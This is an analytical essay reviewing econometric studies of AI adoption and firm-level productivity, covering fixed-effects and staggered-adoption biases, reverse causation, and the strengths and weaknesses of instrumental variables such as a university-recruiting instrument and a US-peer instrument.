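*Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023) uses data from Germany's yearly innovation survey. In the survey for 2018, firms reported whether they used any of four kinds of AI, such as image recognition or machine learning. Of 5,851 firms, 409 did. They had 245 employees on average, compared with 84 at the other firms, and half of them did R&D continuously, compared with a fifth of the others.

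The regression relates the logarithm of sales to the logarithms of employment, capital and purchases, and to a variable that is 1 for AI users and 0 for other firms. The coefficient on that variable is therefore a difference in revenue-based TFP. As a rule of thumb, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error.

| Comparison | Coefficient on AI use | Standard error |
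|---|---|---|
| Level in 2018, controlling for inputs only | 0.139 | 0.029 |
| Level in 2018, also controlling for age, R&D, new technology, software spending and industry | 0.055–0.057 | 0.029 |
| Growth from 2017 to 2018, controlling for growth in inputs | 0.012 | 0.007 |

In the simplest comparison, AI users sold about 15% more than other firms with the same inputs. Controlling for things like R&D, industry and software spending cut this gap to about 6%, so these factors accounted for more than half of it. Similar differences between firms may explain some of the rest. But software spending can include spending on AI, in which case controlling for it removes part of the real effect.

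The third row looks like a fixed-effects estimate, and Czarnitzki and colleagues present it as one, but only part of the equation is in differences. They had sales and inputs for two years and the AI answers for one. They therefore compared the sales growth of AI users with that of other firms, given how fast their inputs grew, and assumed that a firm using AI in 2018 had invested in it recently. The result is that productivity grew 1.2 percentage points faster at AI users, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. (Their instrumental-variable estimates are larger in every comparison.)

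This design removes lasting differences between firms in the level of productivity, but not in its growth. The regression also has no controls for industry or R&D, so AI users may have grown faster because many of them were in fast-growing industries. The design could also miss a real effect. If AI raised a firm's productivity by 5% in 2015 and kept it there, the firm's growth from 2017 to 2018 would not include that gain.

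The other coefficients suggest that differencing distorts the estimates substantially in these data. In levels, the exponents for labour, capital and purchases add up to 1.03, so a firm that doubles all its inputs roughly doubles its sales. In differences they add up to only 0.57, which would mean that doubling every input raises sales by less than half. That is hard to believe of German firms. Measurement error in the inputs would produce this pattern, and firms that hire before the extra sales arrive would contribute to it.

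### The UK panel

Hainsworth (2023), in *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?*, linked official surveys to the UK business register and followed 457 firms from 2015 to 2019. In a pooled regression of the logarithm of revenue per employee, the coefficient on AI was 0.3, meaning that firms with AI had about 35% more revenue per employee. The coefficient was the same with and without controls for size, industry and cloud computing. It was also the same with a lag of zero, one or two years, which Hainsworth included in case AI takes time to have an effect.

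The survey asked about AI only in 2019, so Hainsworth assumed that firms using it then had used it since 2015. Each firm's AI variable is therefore the same in all five years, and lagging it changes only which years are in the sample, so the stability across lags is not evidence about timing. The 35% depends on the biggest firms. Without observations above the 95th percentile of revenue, the coefficient fell to 0.1 with no controls, which was not statistically significant, and to 0.2 with them.

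Firm fixed effects absorb any variable that never changes within a firm, so its effect cannot be estimated separately. In the fixed-effects regressions, Hainsworth replaced the AI variable with one for the use of big data, meaning data from sources such as smart devices or social media.

| Lag | Pooled coefficient on AI use | Fixed-effects coefficient on big-data use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | −0.01 |
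| 1 year | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| 2 years | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

None of the big-data estimates differs clearly from zero. The study's abstract concludes that AI adoption has no statistically significant impact on labour productivity, but AI use and big-data use are different measures, with a correlation of only 0.31. The big-data answers came from 2015 and 2019, and Hainsworth filled gaps with a firm's earlier answer, so a firm that started in 2016 may count as a user only from 2019. Even for big data, the standard error of 0.02 is too large to rule out an effect of up to about 3%.

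Cloud computing is a fairer test of what the firm constants do because it appears in both sets of regressions. Its coefficient fell from 0.2 in the pooled regression to 0.002 with firm constants. Firms with cloud computing were much more productive than firms without it, but they did not become noticeably more productive when they adopted it. Hainsworth acknowledges that the same could be true of AI, but the panel can't be used to check because firms were asked about AI only once.

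### When firms adopt AI at different dates

Data that record when each firm adopted AI solve this problem but create another. AI input is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards, and firms adopt in different years. Economists have often analysed data of this kind with two-way fixed effects regressions, which include firm and year constants together. In *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) counted such regressions in 26 of the 100 most cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019. They explain that, even with parallel trends, the estimate can be wrong if the effect differs between firms or changes over time.

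Suppose AI raises a firm's productivity by 2% in the first year of use and by 8% in the second, and nothing else changes. One firm adopts in year 2 and another in year 3.

| Gain in productivity from AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Late adopter | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The regression averages two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, the early adopter gains 2% and the late adopter nothing, which gives an estimate of 2%. From year 2 to year 3, the late adopter adopts AI, so the early adopter serves as the comparison. The late adopter gains 2% while the early adopter gains another 6%, which gives an estimate of −4%. The average is −1%, even though AI raised productivity in every year that either firm used it, by 4% on average.

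*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) calls the second kind of comparison "forbidden". It doesn't bias the estimate if the effect stays constant. If the early adopter's gain had stayed at 2%, both comparisons would have given 2%. But when the early adopter's gain is still growing, the second comparison subtracts that growth from the late adopter's gain as if it were a trend common to all firms.

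The same problem can be written in terms of weights. In the example,

estimate = 1 × 2% − ½ × 8% + ½ × 2% = −1%

The early adopter's second-year gain, the largest of the three, has a negative weight. According to *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), negative weights are most likely for early adopters and for the last years of a panel. Those are the firms and years in which slow gains from AI would have had time to appear.

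Negative weights are even more likely when AI input is measured as a share of employees rather than as a yes-or-no variable. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille describe a reanalysis of a study of newspapers and voter turnout, where the input was the number of newspapers in a county. In that reanalysis, 4,605 of the 10,077 effects that entered the estimate had negative weights. One suggested remedy for yes-or-no adoption is to drop the last years of the data, when most firms have adopted, but in a study of AI this would remove the years with the most AI.

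A stacked comparison keeps those years, as long as some firms have still not adopted. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) sets out the steps. To study firms that adopted in 2018, the economist might combine their records from 2015 to 2020 with those of firms that had not adopted by 2020. For the 2019 adopters, the economist builds a second dataset covering 2016 to 2021, adding firms that had not adopted by 2021. The economist then stacks the datasets and runs one regression, with separate firm and year constants for each dataset. This compares each adopter only with firms that have no AI effect of their own. If the example had a third firm that never adopted and whose productivity stayed flat, comparing the other two firms with it would correctly give effects of 2% and then 8% for the early adopter, and 2% for the late one.

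Stacking still depends on parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that it weights each group of adopters by statistical features such as the number of adopters, not by economic importance, so its average is not always the one an economist would choose. The comparison firms may also be a poor match for the adopters. *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes giving more weight to those with the most similar characteristics or past results. Reweighting doesn't help once nearly every firm uses AI, and the firms that hold out longest are likely to be unusual.

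Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, used a related method on Irish firms from 2013 to 2024. It estimates the change in productivity separately for each number of years after adoption, so it can show whether the effect grows or fades. They also matched adopters with firms that had looked about as likely to adopt. On average, the gains were small, delayed and temporary. They were larger, quicker and more persistent at firms that used AI for marketing, administration or IT security, or that automated whole workflows. Even with matching, some of these firms may have been reorganising at the same time, which could have raised productivity without AI.

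## Reverse causation and the tests for it

Fixed effects and matching do not show whether the productivity or the AI came first. Reverse causation occurs when high or rising productivity leads a firm to invest in AI. This can look the same in the data as a benefit from AI, because productivity and AI input rise together in both cases.

Firms that adopt a technology can differ from other firms long before it arrives. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) traces employment back to 1978 at the sites of US firms that reported using AI, robots or other technologies in 2016–2018. AI users' sites were already larger and growing faster than others decades before AI spread. Robot users' sites grew 0.8% a year faster than others up to 1998 but only 0.4% a year faster afterwards, when robots were spreading, so robots are unlikely to explain their faster growth.

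The study covers employment, not productivity, and has no adoption dates. It also includes sites that the firms bought later, and successful firms may buy sites that are already growing. The study is still a good reason for caution. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against estimating the effects of such technologies from ordinary regressions or from comparisons of firms before and after adoption.

### How productivity can lead to AI

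One way productivity can lead to AI hiring is through spare cash, since productive firms tend to earn more and AI specialists are expensive. Babina and colleagues tested which characteristics of listed US firms in 2010 predicted growth in their share of AI workers by 2018, and cash was among the strongest predictors. A firm that held 10 percentage points more of its assets in cash than an otherwise similar firm increased its AI share by about a third of a standard deviation more (a standard deviation measures how widely firms typically differ).

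Firms' TFP in 2010 did not clearly predict their AI hiring, but this is weak evidence against reverse causation. Babina and colleagues calculated TFP after removing each firm's own average, so their measure shows whether a firm was more productive than usual in 2010, not whether it was generally productive.

Management quality can also bias the estimate, because better managers may both raise productivity and take up AI sooner. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of European and US firms that 71% of those using AI had a formal system for monitoring their performance, compared with 46% of the others. Strictly, good management is a common cause rather than a case of reverse causation, but it biases the estimate in the same way.

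Expected growth is the hardest source of reverse causation to deal with. A firm that has just signed a large contract for next year may hire AI specialists now to prepare for it. The hiring then comes before the growth, even though the firm hired because it expected to grow.

| Route | What firm fixed effects remove | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Spare cash | The advantage of a firm that always has plenty of cash | A windfall or a few unusually good years |
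| Better managers | The advantage of a firm that is well run throughout | A new chief executive, or management that keeps improving |
| Expected growth | Very little | Hiring ahead of growth that the firm foresees |

### AI this year, productivity next year

The simplest remedy is to compare a firm's AI input this year with its productivity next year, as Zeng and colleagues do for Chinese firms. Next year's productivity can't be the cause of this year's AI hiring, but reverse causation is still possible. A firm may be able to afford AI specialists because it is already productive this year, and much of that productivity usually carries over into the next.

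Suppose that AI has no effect at all, that firms hire AI specialists in proportion to their current productivity, and that a fraction ρ of any productivity advantage survives from one year to the next. Then

false effect with a lag of k years = ρ^k × false effect with no lag

If ρ is 0.8 and a same-year regression gives a false effect of 5%, a one-year lag still gives 4%, a three-year lag 2.6% and a five-year lag 1.6%. A real effect that takes time to build up would instead grow over the first few lags, so comparing estimates at several lags is more informative than looking at any single one.

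Controlling for this year's productivity would solve the problem in this example, because the regression would then compare firms that are equally productive today but have different amounts of AI. The estimate would still be biased if managers know something about next year that this year's productivity doesn't reflect, such as the signed contract.

Babina and colleagues put more time between AI hiring and growth by relating hiring from 2010 to 2015 to firms' growth from 2015 to 2020, and the results resembled their main ones. They also controlled for each firm's growth from 2000 to 2008, in case fast growers simply kept growing, and for its stock market valuation in 2010, which partly reflects the growth that investors expect. These controls make reverse causation less likely, but they can't capture plans that managers made after 2010 or kept from investors.

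### Leads and lags

A lead-lag regression checks whether firms were already pulling ahead before they hired. It relates a firm's results in one year to its AI hiring in earlier and later years. Babina and colleagues used this form:

y_it = Σ δ_k ΔAI_i,t−k + firm constant + industry-by-year constant + state-by-year constant + ε_it, with k from −2 to 5

Here y is the logarithm of sales or employment, and ΔAI is the one-year change in the firm's share of AI workers. When k is positive, δ_k relates today's sales to past hiring. When k is negative, it relates today's sales to hiring one or two years later, called a lead. Future hiring can't cause today's sales, so if the coefficients on the leads are clearly positive, growth probably came before AI.

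This design also suits AI hiring because about 70% of the firms that hired AI workers did so in more than one year, so they have no single adoption date for a before-and-after comparison.

Babina and colleagues found no clear sign of faster growth in the two years before AI hiring, and sales rose only two to three years after it. This timing is evidence against the simplest version of the cash route, in which a firm's sales rise first and it then spends some of the money on AI.

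A flat pre-trend doesn't rule out the possibility that a firm hired AI specialists because it expected to grow. Suppose a retailer decides in 2013 to open new stores in 2016, and hires AI specialists in 2014 to plan deliveries to them. Its sales are flat before the hiring and rise two years after it, as they would if AI took two years to raise sales. A flat pre-trend also doesn't rule out the effect of a new chief executive who arrives in the year of the hiring.

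Slow differences in growth are also easy to miss. If adopters grow 0.4% a year faster for reasons unrelated to AI, as robot users' sites did after 1998, the gap adds up to only 0.8% over two years of leads but more than 3% over eight years. With only two leads, the test may show no significant pre-trend just because the gap was too small to detect. The test also covers sales and employment rather than productivity, which could have followed a different path.

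### Instrumental variables

A more convincing test needs something that changes a firm's AI input for reasons unrelated to how well the firm is doing. An instrumental variable has to meet two conditions:

- It must affect how much AI the firm takes up.
- It must have no other connection with the firm's productivity.

The second condition is called the exclusion condition. With one instrument, the estimate is a ratio:

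effect of AI = (change in productivity per unit of the instrument) ÷ (change in AI input per unit of the instrument)

Suppose a government chooses regions for AI training grants by lottery. In those regions, firms' share of AI workers rises by half a percentage point more than elsewhere, and their productivity rises by 1% more. The estimated effect is then a 2% rise in productivity for each percentage point increase in the share of AI workers. Without a lottery, governments may favour regions that are already doing well. This is a possible problem for Zeng and colleagues' instrument, which is based on regional policy.

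Economists can check the first condition by regressing AI input on the instrument, a step called the first stage. The F-statistic from that regression measures how clearly the instrument predicts AI input. The exclusion condition is an assumption that checks can make more or less plausible but can't prove.

### The university instrument

Babina and colleagues built an instrument from the universities where firms recruited before companies widely sought AI skills. Companies' interest in AI became widespread around 2012, and too few people had the training. Firms that already recruited from universities with strong AI research could find AI graduates more easily than other firms.

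To identify these universities, Babina and colleagues linked 689 US research institutions to a database of academic papers. They made a list of 355 AI journals and conferences and used it to identify AI researchers. A university counts as strong in AI if it was in the top 5% by number of AI researchers in any year from 2005 to 2009. Smaller universities could also qualify if AI researchers made up an unusually large share of their staff. The resumes then showed where each firm's science and engineering staff in 2010 had studied. The instrument for firm i is

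instrument_i = Σ s_iu × strong_u

where s_iu is the share of those staff who graduated from university u, and strong_u is 1 for a university strong in AI and 0 for any other. If 30 of a firm's 100 engineers in 2010 came from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford and the rest from universities without strong AI research, its instrument is 0.3.

For this to predict AI hiring, strong universities have to produce more AI graduates, and firms have to keep returning to the same universities. The data support both. From 2012 to 2018, the share of new graduates who went into AI jobs tripled to about 1.5% at the strong universities and stayed below 0.5% at the others. The average firm hired 44% of its new graduates from five universities, although the five largest universities produced only 7% of all new graduates. The universities where a firm recruited before 2010 also predicted which universities its later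 AI workers came from.

In the first stage, firms with a one-standard-deviation higher instrument increased their AI share by 0.42 to 0.61 standard deviations more, depending on the controls. The F-statistics ranged from 12.7 to 19.3.

These F-statistics exceed the usual threshold but not the strictest one. Keane and Neal (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, explain that many economists stop worrying about weak instruments once F exceeds 10. An F above 16.4 ensures that a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of at most 10%. Keeping the rate at 5% with the standard significance test requires an F above 104.7.

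Lee, McCrary and colleagues, in *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV*, propose keeping weaker instruments but enlarging the standard errors to compensate. They applied this correction to 61 papers from the *American Economic Review*, and it enlarged the standard error by at least 49% in a quarter of the estimates. With all its controls, the university instrument gives an effect on sales only 2.1 times its standard error. A 7% larger standard error would make the effect insignificant, and the correction for an F of about 19 is much larger. The estimates with fewer controls are more than three times their standard errors and would remain significant after the correction.

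### How well the university instrument meets the exclusion condition

Babina and colleagues found no sign that firms had seen the AI boom coming and built up ties with these universities in advance: between 2005 and 2010, firms with a high value of the instrument did not increase the share of graduates they hired from the strong universities. These firms also had not grown faster than others from 2000 to 2008, so they weren't just better firms that had always grown quickly.

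Firms could also have influenced universities, if companies that cared about AI had funded the research. But universities whose graduates worked at firms that later invested in AI had not expanded their AI research unusually fast from 2005 to 2010. The results were also similar when Babina and colleagues measured research strength in 2000–2004, and when they left out Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois one at a time.

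The most serious doubt is that a university strong in AI probably also produces good programmers, engineers and managers, who could help a firm grow without using any AI. Babina and colleagues therefore controlled for how much each firm recruited from universities strong in other areas of computer science, and from the ten universities ranked highest by *U.S. News & World Report*.

Those controls are helpful but rough. The computer science control measures how many of a university's researchers work in the field, not how good its graduates are. The top ten leaves out Carnegie Mellon, UCLA and Illinois, which all count as strong in AI. Babina and colleagues also rebuilt the instrument using only staff without science or engineering degrees. The results were similar, so the original results don't depend on firms having recruited programmers from these universities. But a university's economists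 and business graduates may also be unusually good.

The check on growth before 2008 doesn't settle this either. Good software engineers may have become much more valuable after 2010, as firms moved their business to smartphones and cloud computing. A firm with many of them would then have started to grow faster around the time it started hiring AI workers.

Location raises a similar problem. Firms hired 38% of their new graduates from universities in their headquarters state, so a high value of the instrument partly reflects being near a strong university. When Babina and colleagues added a constant for each state, the estimated effect on sales fell by about a third. These constants remove growth common to all of California, for example, but not any extra growth around Stanford.

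The instrumental-variable estimates for revenue per employee and TFP were not statistically significant. Hiring better graduates would most likely push those estimates up, so graduate quality doesn't explain the lack of significance, but low precision might.

### The BIS and EIB study of European firms

Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank (EIB), tried a different instrument. They combined company accounts with the EIB's yearly survey, from 2019 to 2024, of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the US. A firm counts as an AI user if it uses "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of its business, so some users may only be analysing large datasets.

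Aldasoro and colleagues used American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI, since conditions in Europe don't drive American firms' decisions. For each European firm, they found the five most similar US firms in the same sector and size class. They judged similarity by investment per employee, whether a firm had issued bonds or shares, whether it had introduced new products or processes, and whether it had a formal system for monitoring performance. The European firm got a value of 1 if at least three of the five US firms used AI, and 0 otherwise.

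They then related employment and revenue per employee to this predicted value. The controls included the firm's assets, profitability and debt, and a constant for each sector in each country and year.

| Outcome | Coefficient on the firm's own AI use | Coefficient on AI use predicted from US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Log revenue per employee, without financial controls | 0.162 | 0.156 |
| Log revenue per employee, with financial controls | 0.028 | 0.041 |
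| Log employment, with financial controls | 0.079 | −0.012 |

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that AI raises labour productivity by 4% (standard error 1.9 percentage points) and does not reduce employment. Their employment estimate is not statistically different from zero.

But the 4% is the difference in revenue per employee between European firms whose US counterparts mostly use AI and those whose counterparts mostly don't, not the effect of adopting AI. Estimating that effect requires dividing the 4% by the difference in AI use between the two groups, as in the ratio above. Aldasoro and colleagues instead put the predicted value directly into the regression, and they report no first-stage F-statistic. If the two groups used AI equally often, the 4% would have nothing to do with AI. If the first group were 20 percentage points more likely to use AI, the implied effect would be more than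 20%.

The exclusion condition is also doubtful. Two firms of the same size class in the same country, sector and year can get different predicted values only if they differ in investment, innovation, financing or performance monitoring. Each of these could affect productivity directly, and the regression has no controls for innovation or monitoring. A well-managed firm will tend to be matched with well-managed US firms, which are more likely to use AI, so the instrument reintroduces the bias from management quality that it was supposed to remove.

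The results for innovation show how serious this is. Firms that used AI were 3.5 percentage points more likely to have introduced something new to the firm, compared with 7.8 points for firms that were merely predicted to use it. Aldasoro and colleagues treat this as evidence that AI adopters are more innovative, even though they used innovation to predict AI use.

Because employment didn't fall, they also attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening (more capital per worker). That doesn't follow, since TFP or prices may have risen instead, and they did not estimate TFP.

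The estimates differ by firm size. Predicted AI use was associated with about 8% more revenue per employee at firms with at least 250 employees and 4% more at firms with 50 to 249. At smaller firms, the estimates were negative but not statistically significant.

AI also seemed to have a larger effect in firms that invested more in training and software. When a firm's yearly spending on training was higher by 1% of its total assets, the estimated effect of AI was 5.9 percentage points larger. For the same extra spending on software and data, the effect was 2.4 points larger, and for buildings it was 0.7 points larger. Spending on machinery, R&D and reorganisation made no clear difference.

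An extra 1% of assets is a lot to spend on training, equal to €1 million a year for a firm with €100 million of assets. Firms willing to spend that much probably differ in other ways, and the data have no instrument for training, so the results don't reliably estimate what a training budget adds. They are still a reason to study AI and training together, since it makes sense that staff need training and good data to get much out of AI.

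### Why instrumented estimates are often much larger

If reverse causation inflates ordinary estimates, instruments should reduce them. In studies of AI they often do the opposite. Czarnitzki and colleagues used three instruments for German firms: how many firms in the same industry had taken up AI, how much the firm had spent on innovation per employee, and whether internal resistance had held up its innovation projects. (*Does artificial intelligence enhance firm productivity?* (2024), a study of Irish firms, also uses differences in adoption between industries.)

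| German firms | Ordinary regression | With instruments | With instruments and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on AI use, level of log sales in 2018 | 0.055–0.057 | 1.18–1.23 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Coefficient on AI use, growth in log sales, 2017–2018 | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.044 |

The reweighting makes firms without AI resemble AI users in their inputs and other characteristics. Without it, the instrumented estimate implies that AI users sell more than three times as much as other firms with the same staff, equipment and purchases. Czarnitzki and colleagues call the estimates "somewhat high", and no plausible use of AI in 2018 could have tripled the sales of an average German firm.

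The likeliest explanation is that the exclusion condition fails. Even a small failure can do great damage, because the calculation divides it by the first stage:

estimate = true effect + (direct effect of the instrument on productivity ÷ effect of the instrument on AI input)

In the German first stage, an extra €10,000 of innovation spending per employee raised the chance of using AI by about 3.3 percentage points. If that spending were the only instrument, and it also raised sales by 2% through better products that involved no AI, the estimate would be too high by 0.02/0.033, or about 0.6, which is half of the German result.

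Czarnitzki and colleagues argue that they avoid this by controlling for whether a firm does R&D continuously and whether it has acquired new technology. But both controls are yes-or-no variables, so they can't fully account for how much a firm spent.

Internal resistance is also a strange instrument, because firms that reported it were 3.5 percentage points more likely to use AI, when one would expect them to be less likely. This is probably because only firms that try to innovate run into resistance. If so, the instrument also partly measures how innovative a firm is. The three instruments passed a standard test of whether they produce consistent estimates, but they would also pass if all three were biased in the same direction.

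Weak instruments can also produce large estimates. An instrumental-variable estimate divides the instrument's effect on productivity by its effect on AI input. When the instrument barely changes AI input, the divisor is small and uncertain, so chance can make the estimate very large or very small. Researchers may then be more likely to publish the large estimates, because only those are statistically significant when standard errors are big.

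An instrumented estimate can also be larger because it describes an unusual group of firms. The university instrument measures the effect for firms that hired more AI workers because the right graduates were available to them. If a shortage of graduates had held back firms with especially good uses for AI, these firms would gain more than the average adopter. The estimate could then be correct for these firms, and useful to a government that wants to train more AI graduates, but overstate what a typical firm would gain.

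Instruments can also correct the downward bias from errors in measuring AI input. In the US results, Babina and colleagues' instrumented growth estimates are about 50% larger than the ordinary ones. The two sets of estimates are not statistically different, so the gap may be chance, but measurement error could account for much of it. Babina and colleagues also suggest that some firms invest in AI because their existing business has poor prospects, which would make the ordinary estimates too low. Measurement error can't plausibly explain the German levels, because the ordinary regression would then have to be recovering only about 5% of the true effect.

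### Gains taken from rivals

Even a perfect instrument doesn't correct for AI's effect on the comparison firms. If AI helps a firm take customers from competitors, the competitors' productivity falls, and those competitors are often the firms without AI in the comparison group.

Two hypothetical firms each have 50 employees and $10 million in revenue. One adopts AI and wins $500,000 of sales from the other, and neither changes its headcount. The adopter's revenue per employee rises by 5% and its rival's falls by 5%, so a difference-in-differences estimate is 10%, twice the adopter's actual gain. The two firms together still have $20 million in revenue and 100 employees, so their combined revenue per employee is unchanged.

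With a hundred rivals instead of one, each would lose very little and the estimate would be close to 5%. That would be accurate for the adopter, but it would still be a poor guide to what would happen if every firm adopted AI. Falling productivity among non-adopters is a warning sign, though it could also have other causes.

Industry totals help show how much of the gain comes from rivals. Babina and colleagues found that among listed firms, industries with more AI hiring had faster growth in both sales and employment, which suggests that adopters weren't only taking business from listed competitors in the same industry. Growth was also faster in census data that included private firms, but by less, so some of the listed firms' extra sales may have come from private competitors. Neither comparison accounts for sales taken from firms in other industries, such as when a bank's new payment service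 takes sales from a software company.

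## Evidence from firms' hiring of AI specialists

Tania Babina, Alex He and colleagues found in a 2024 study that US companies that hired more AI specialists in the 2010s grew faster than others but did not become measurably more productive. In a 2026 study with Renhao Jiang, Babina and He found that companies that hired more AI specialists after 2018 also became more productive.

### Growth without higher productivity, 2010–2018

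In a long-difference analysis of about 1,000 listed firms outside the technology sector, Babina and colleagues related each firm's growth from 2010 to 2018 to the rise in its share of AI workers, as counted from resumes. They compared firms within the same broad sector and controlled for 2010 characteristics such as firm size, age and cash, and the wages and education of the local workforce.

In firms with one standard deviation more AI hiring, sales grew by 19.5% more, employment by 18.1% more and stock market value by 22.3% more. Controlling for investment in robots, other information technology and conventional data analysis barely changed the results, so AI hiring was not just a stand-in for digital technology in general.

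The extra sales were nearly matched by extra staff, so revenue per employee was only about 1% higher after eight years. The direct estimate of this gain is 1.3%, well within its margin of error, and the estimate for TFP is slightly below zero.

| Outcome, 2010–2018 | Difference for one standard deviation more AI hiring | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | 1.3% | 2.2 |
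| Revenue-based TFP | −0.3% | 3.7 |
| Cost of goods sold | 17.7% | 5.3 |
| Operating expenses | 19.1% | 6.5 |
| Process patents | 1.4% | 5.4 |
| Product patents | 23.9% | 3.1 |
| Trademarks | 13.4% | 7.8 |

Costs rose almost as much as sales at the firms that hired AI specialists, so their cost per dollar of sales hardly changed. The university instrument, with all the controls, gives 32% more sales and 33% more employment, so sales per worker hardly changed either.

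These estimates are too imprecise to show that AI had no effect on productivity. Two standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from about −3% to 6% for revenue per employee and from −8% to 7% for TFP, so a true gain of 0.5% a year, or 4% over the whole period, could easily have gone undetected.

Babina and colleagues note that most research on information technology in the 1980s and 1990s found large productivity gains but mixed effects on firms' growth. AI in the 2010s followed the opposite pattern, with clear effects on growth but little evidence of productivity gains.

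### New products as the source of growth

Babina and colleagues conclude that AI helped firms grow by developing new products rather than by making existing ones more efficiently. They classified patents by whether most of the claims describe a product or a process. AI hiring was associated with about 24% more product patents and no clear change in process patents. It was also associated with more trademarks, which firms register when a product is ready to sell, although that estimate is less certain.

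New products need not raise productivity. For example, a firm with 1,000 employees and $300 million of sales might use AI to design a new appliance. If the appliance brings in another $60 million and the firm hires 200 people to make and sell it, sales and employment both rise by 20%, and revenue per employee stays at $300,000. Revenue per employee would rise only if the new product brought in more revenue per worker than the old ones.

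AI can make new products cheaper to develop because much of the cost comes from failed attempts, and better predictions reduce their number. Babina and colleagues give the example of Moderna, which used AI in developing and producing the first dose of its COVID-19 vaccine in 65 days. Firms can also build AI into what they sell, as Caterpillar did with its machinery. But many of the uses in the same case studies were aimed at efficiency. Caterpillar also used AI to manage its inventory, and the health insurer UnitedHealth used it for medical billing. Any savings from such uses were too small or too rare to show up in the average.

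The gains could also have gone to customers through lower prices. If competition forces a firm to cut its price by as much as its costs fall, neither revenue per employee nor revenue-based TFP rises. Babina and colleagues looked for such hidden gains by checking markups, the margin of price over cost, and found no change. But markups wouldn't change in this case either, so their check would miss these gains. The process patents are better evidence, though firms rarely patent a better way to forecast stock or process bills.

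Investors expected AI to be profitable. In 2019, the economist Daniel Rock found that Google's release of TensorFlow sped up the growth in market value of firms exposed to AI but had no effect on their productivity. Babina and colleagues see this as support for the new-products explanation, because investors will pay for future sales even if the firm needs as many inputs per sale as before. Rock's finding would also be consistent with investors expecting productivity to rise later.

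### Managers with AI skills

*AI Adoption and Firm Performance* (Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues, 2020) covers the same years, using job adverts and a fixed list of AI skills. It excludes the information and professional services industries, which mostly supply AI to others. The share of firms advertising for AI skills rose from 17% in 2010 to 45% in 2018, and the share seeking managers with these skills rose from 4% to 22%.

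Firms whose job adverts shifted towards AI increased their sales faster and invested more. Revenue per employee and profit margins rose with AI hiring in long differences on 1,302 firms, but not in regressions with firm and year fixed effects on 4,868 firms. Neither method showed a link with TFP. The revenue and margin results may differ between methods because noise in the yearly advert shares weakened the fixed-effects estimates, or because other changes over the longer period inflated the long-difference estimates.

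Alekseeva and colleagues then split the adverts by occupation. AI skills among managers accounted for the links with sales, market value, R&D and capital spending, while AI skills among IT staff had no consistent relation with any outcome. Their explanation is that managers usually decide which problem AI should solve, what data it needs and how the firm will use its output.

That is plausible, but a firm that has already decided to build a new business around AI will also look for managers who understand it. The adverts would then reflect the plan to grow rather than cause the growth. These results also concern growth and investment, so they don't show that managers with AI skills make a firm more productive.

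### Productivity gains from 2018 to 2024

In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina and colleagues extended the data on listed US firms to 2024. Their new measure of AI hiring covers skills from machine learning to generative AI and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They found that AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade.

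Long (2026) reports that when a firm's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more from 2018 to 2024, its revenue per employee grew by 6.2 percentage points more and its TFP by 7.5 points more. The figures appear in *Fact of the Week*, a column from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank.

| Gain for one standard deviation more AI hiring | 2010–2018 | 2018–2024 |
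|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee, whole period | 1.3% | 6.2 points |
| Revenue per employee, per year | 0.2% | 1.0 points |
| TFP, whole period | −0.3% | 7.5 points |
| TFP, per year | 0.0% | 1.25 points |

One point a year is a large difference. For a firm that earned $300,000 per employee in 2018, the 6.2 points amount to about $18,600 more per employee by 2024. Babina adds that the gains build up over several years.

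TFP doesn't usually rise more than revenue per employee. Output per worker grows with TFP and with capital per worker, so if both estimates are accurate, firms that hired more AI workers ended up with less capital per worker than similar firms. With a capital exponent of 0.3, the gap of 1.3 points implies about 4% less. The gains therefore didn't come from buying more equipment. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues also found little increase in capital per worker at the typical firm in their survey, and concluded that adopting AI mostly means renting intangible capital. But renting can inflate the TFP estimate, because replacing servers with a cloud service is a form of outsourcing, which raises measured TFP if the measure leaves out purchases.

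Long reports that the results hold with other measures of AI and productivity, and that several alternative explanations don't account for them. One is that firms buy highly productive AI start-ups, which raises their AI share and their productivity without any improvement in their existing operations. Another is that firms move routine jobs abroad, which lowers their costs and makes AI specialists a larger share of their remaining US staff. Existing productivity trends, industry shocks and the pandemic don't explain the results either.

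Layoffs are a separate problem because they raise both the AI share and revenue per employee. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, 100 of them AI specialists, and dismisses 1,000 people from other jobs without losing sales. Its AI share rises from 1.00% to 1.11%, though it has hired nobody and may not have used AI to replace anyone. At a firm with ten specialists, the same layoffs would raise the AI share by only 0.01 points, so the distortion is greatest at firms that already had many AI workers. Such layoffs can't have been typical in the 2010s, because AI hiring was associated with almost as much growth in employment as in sales. Employment growth after 2018 would show whether that was still true.

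Heavier use of equipment could also raise a firm's measured TFP, because its accounts record how much equipment it owns, not how many hours the equipment runs. According to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026), the economist Ernie Tedeschi found that the recent rise in US output per hour came from using existing capital more, while economy-wide TFP barely changed. Heavier use would bias the AI estimate only if the firms hiring AI specialists also increased their equipment use more than other firms did.

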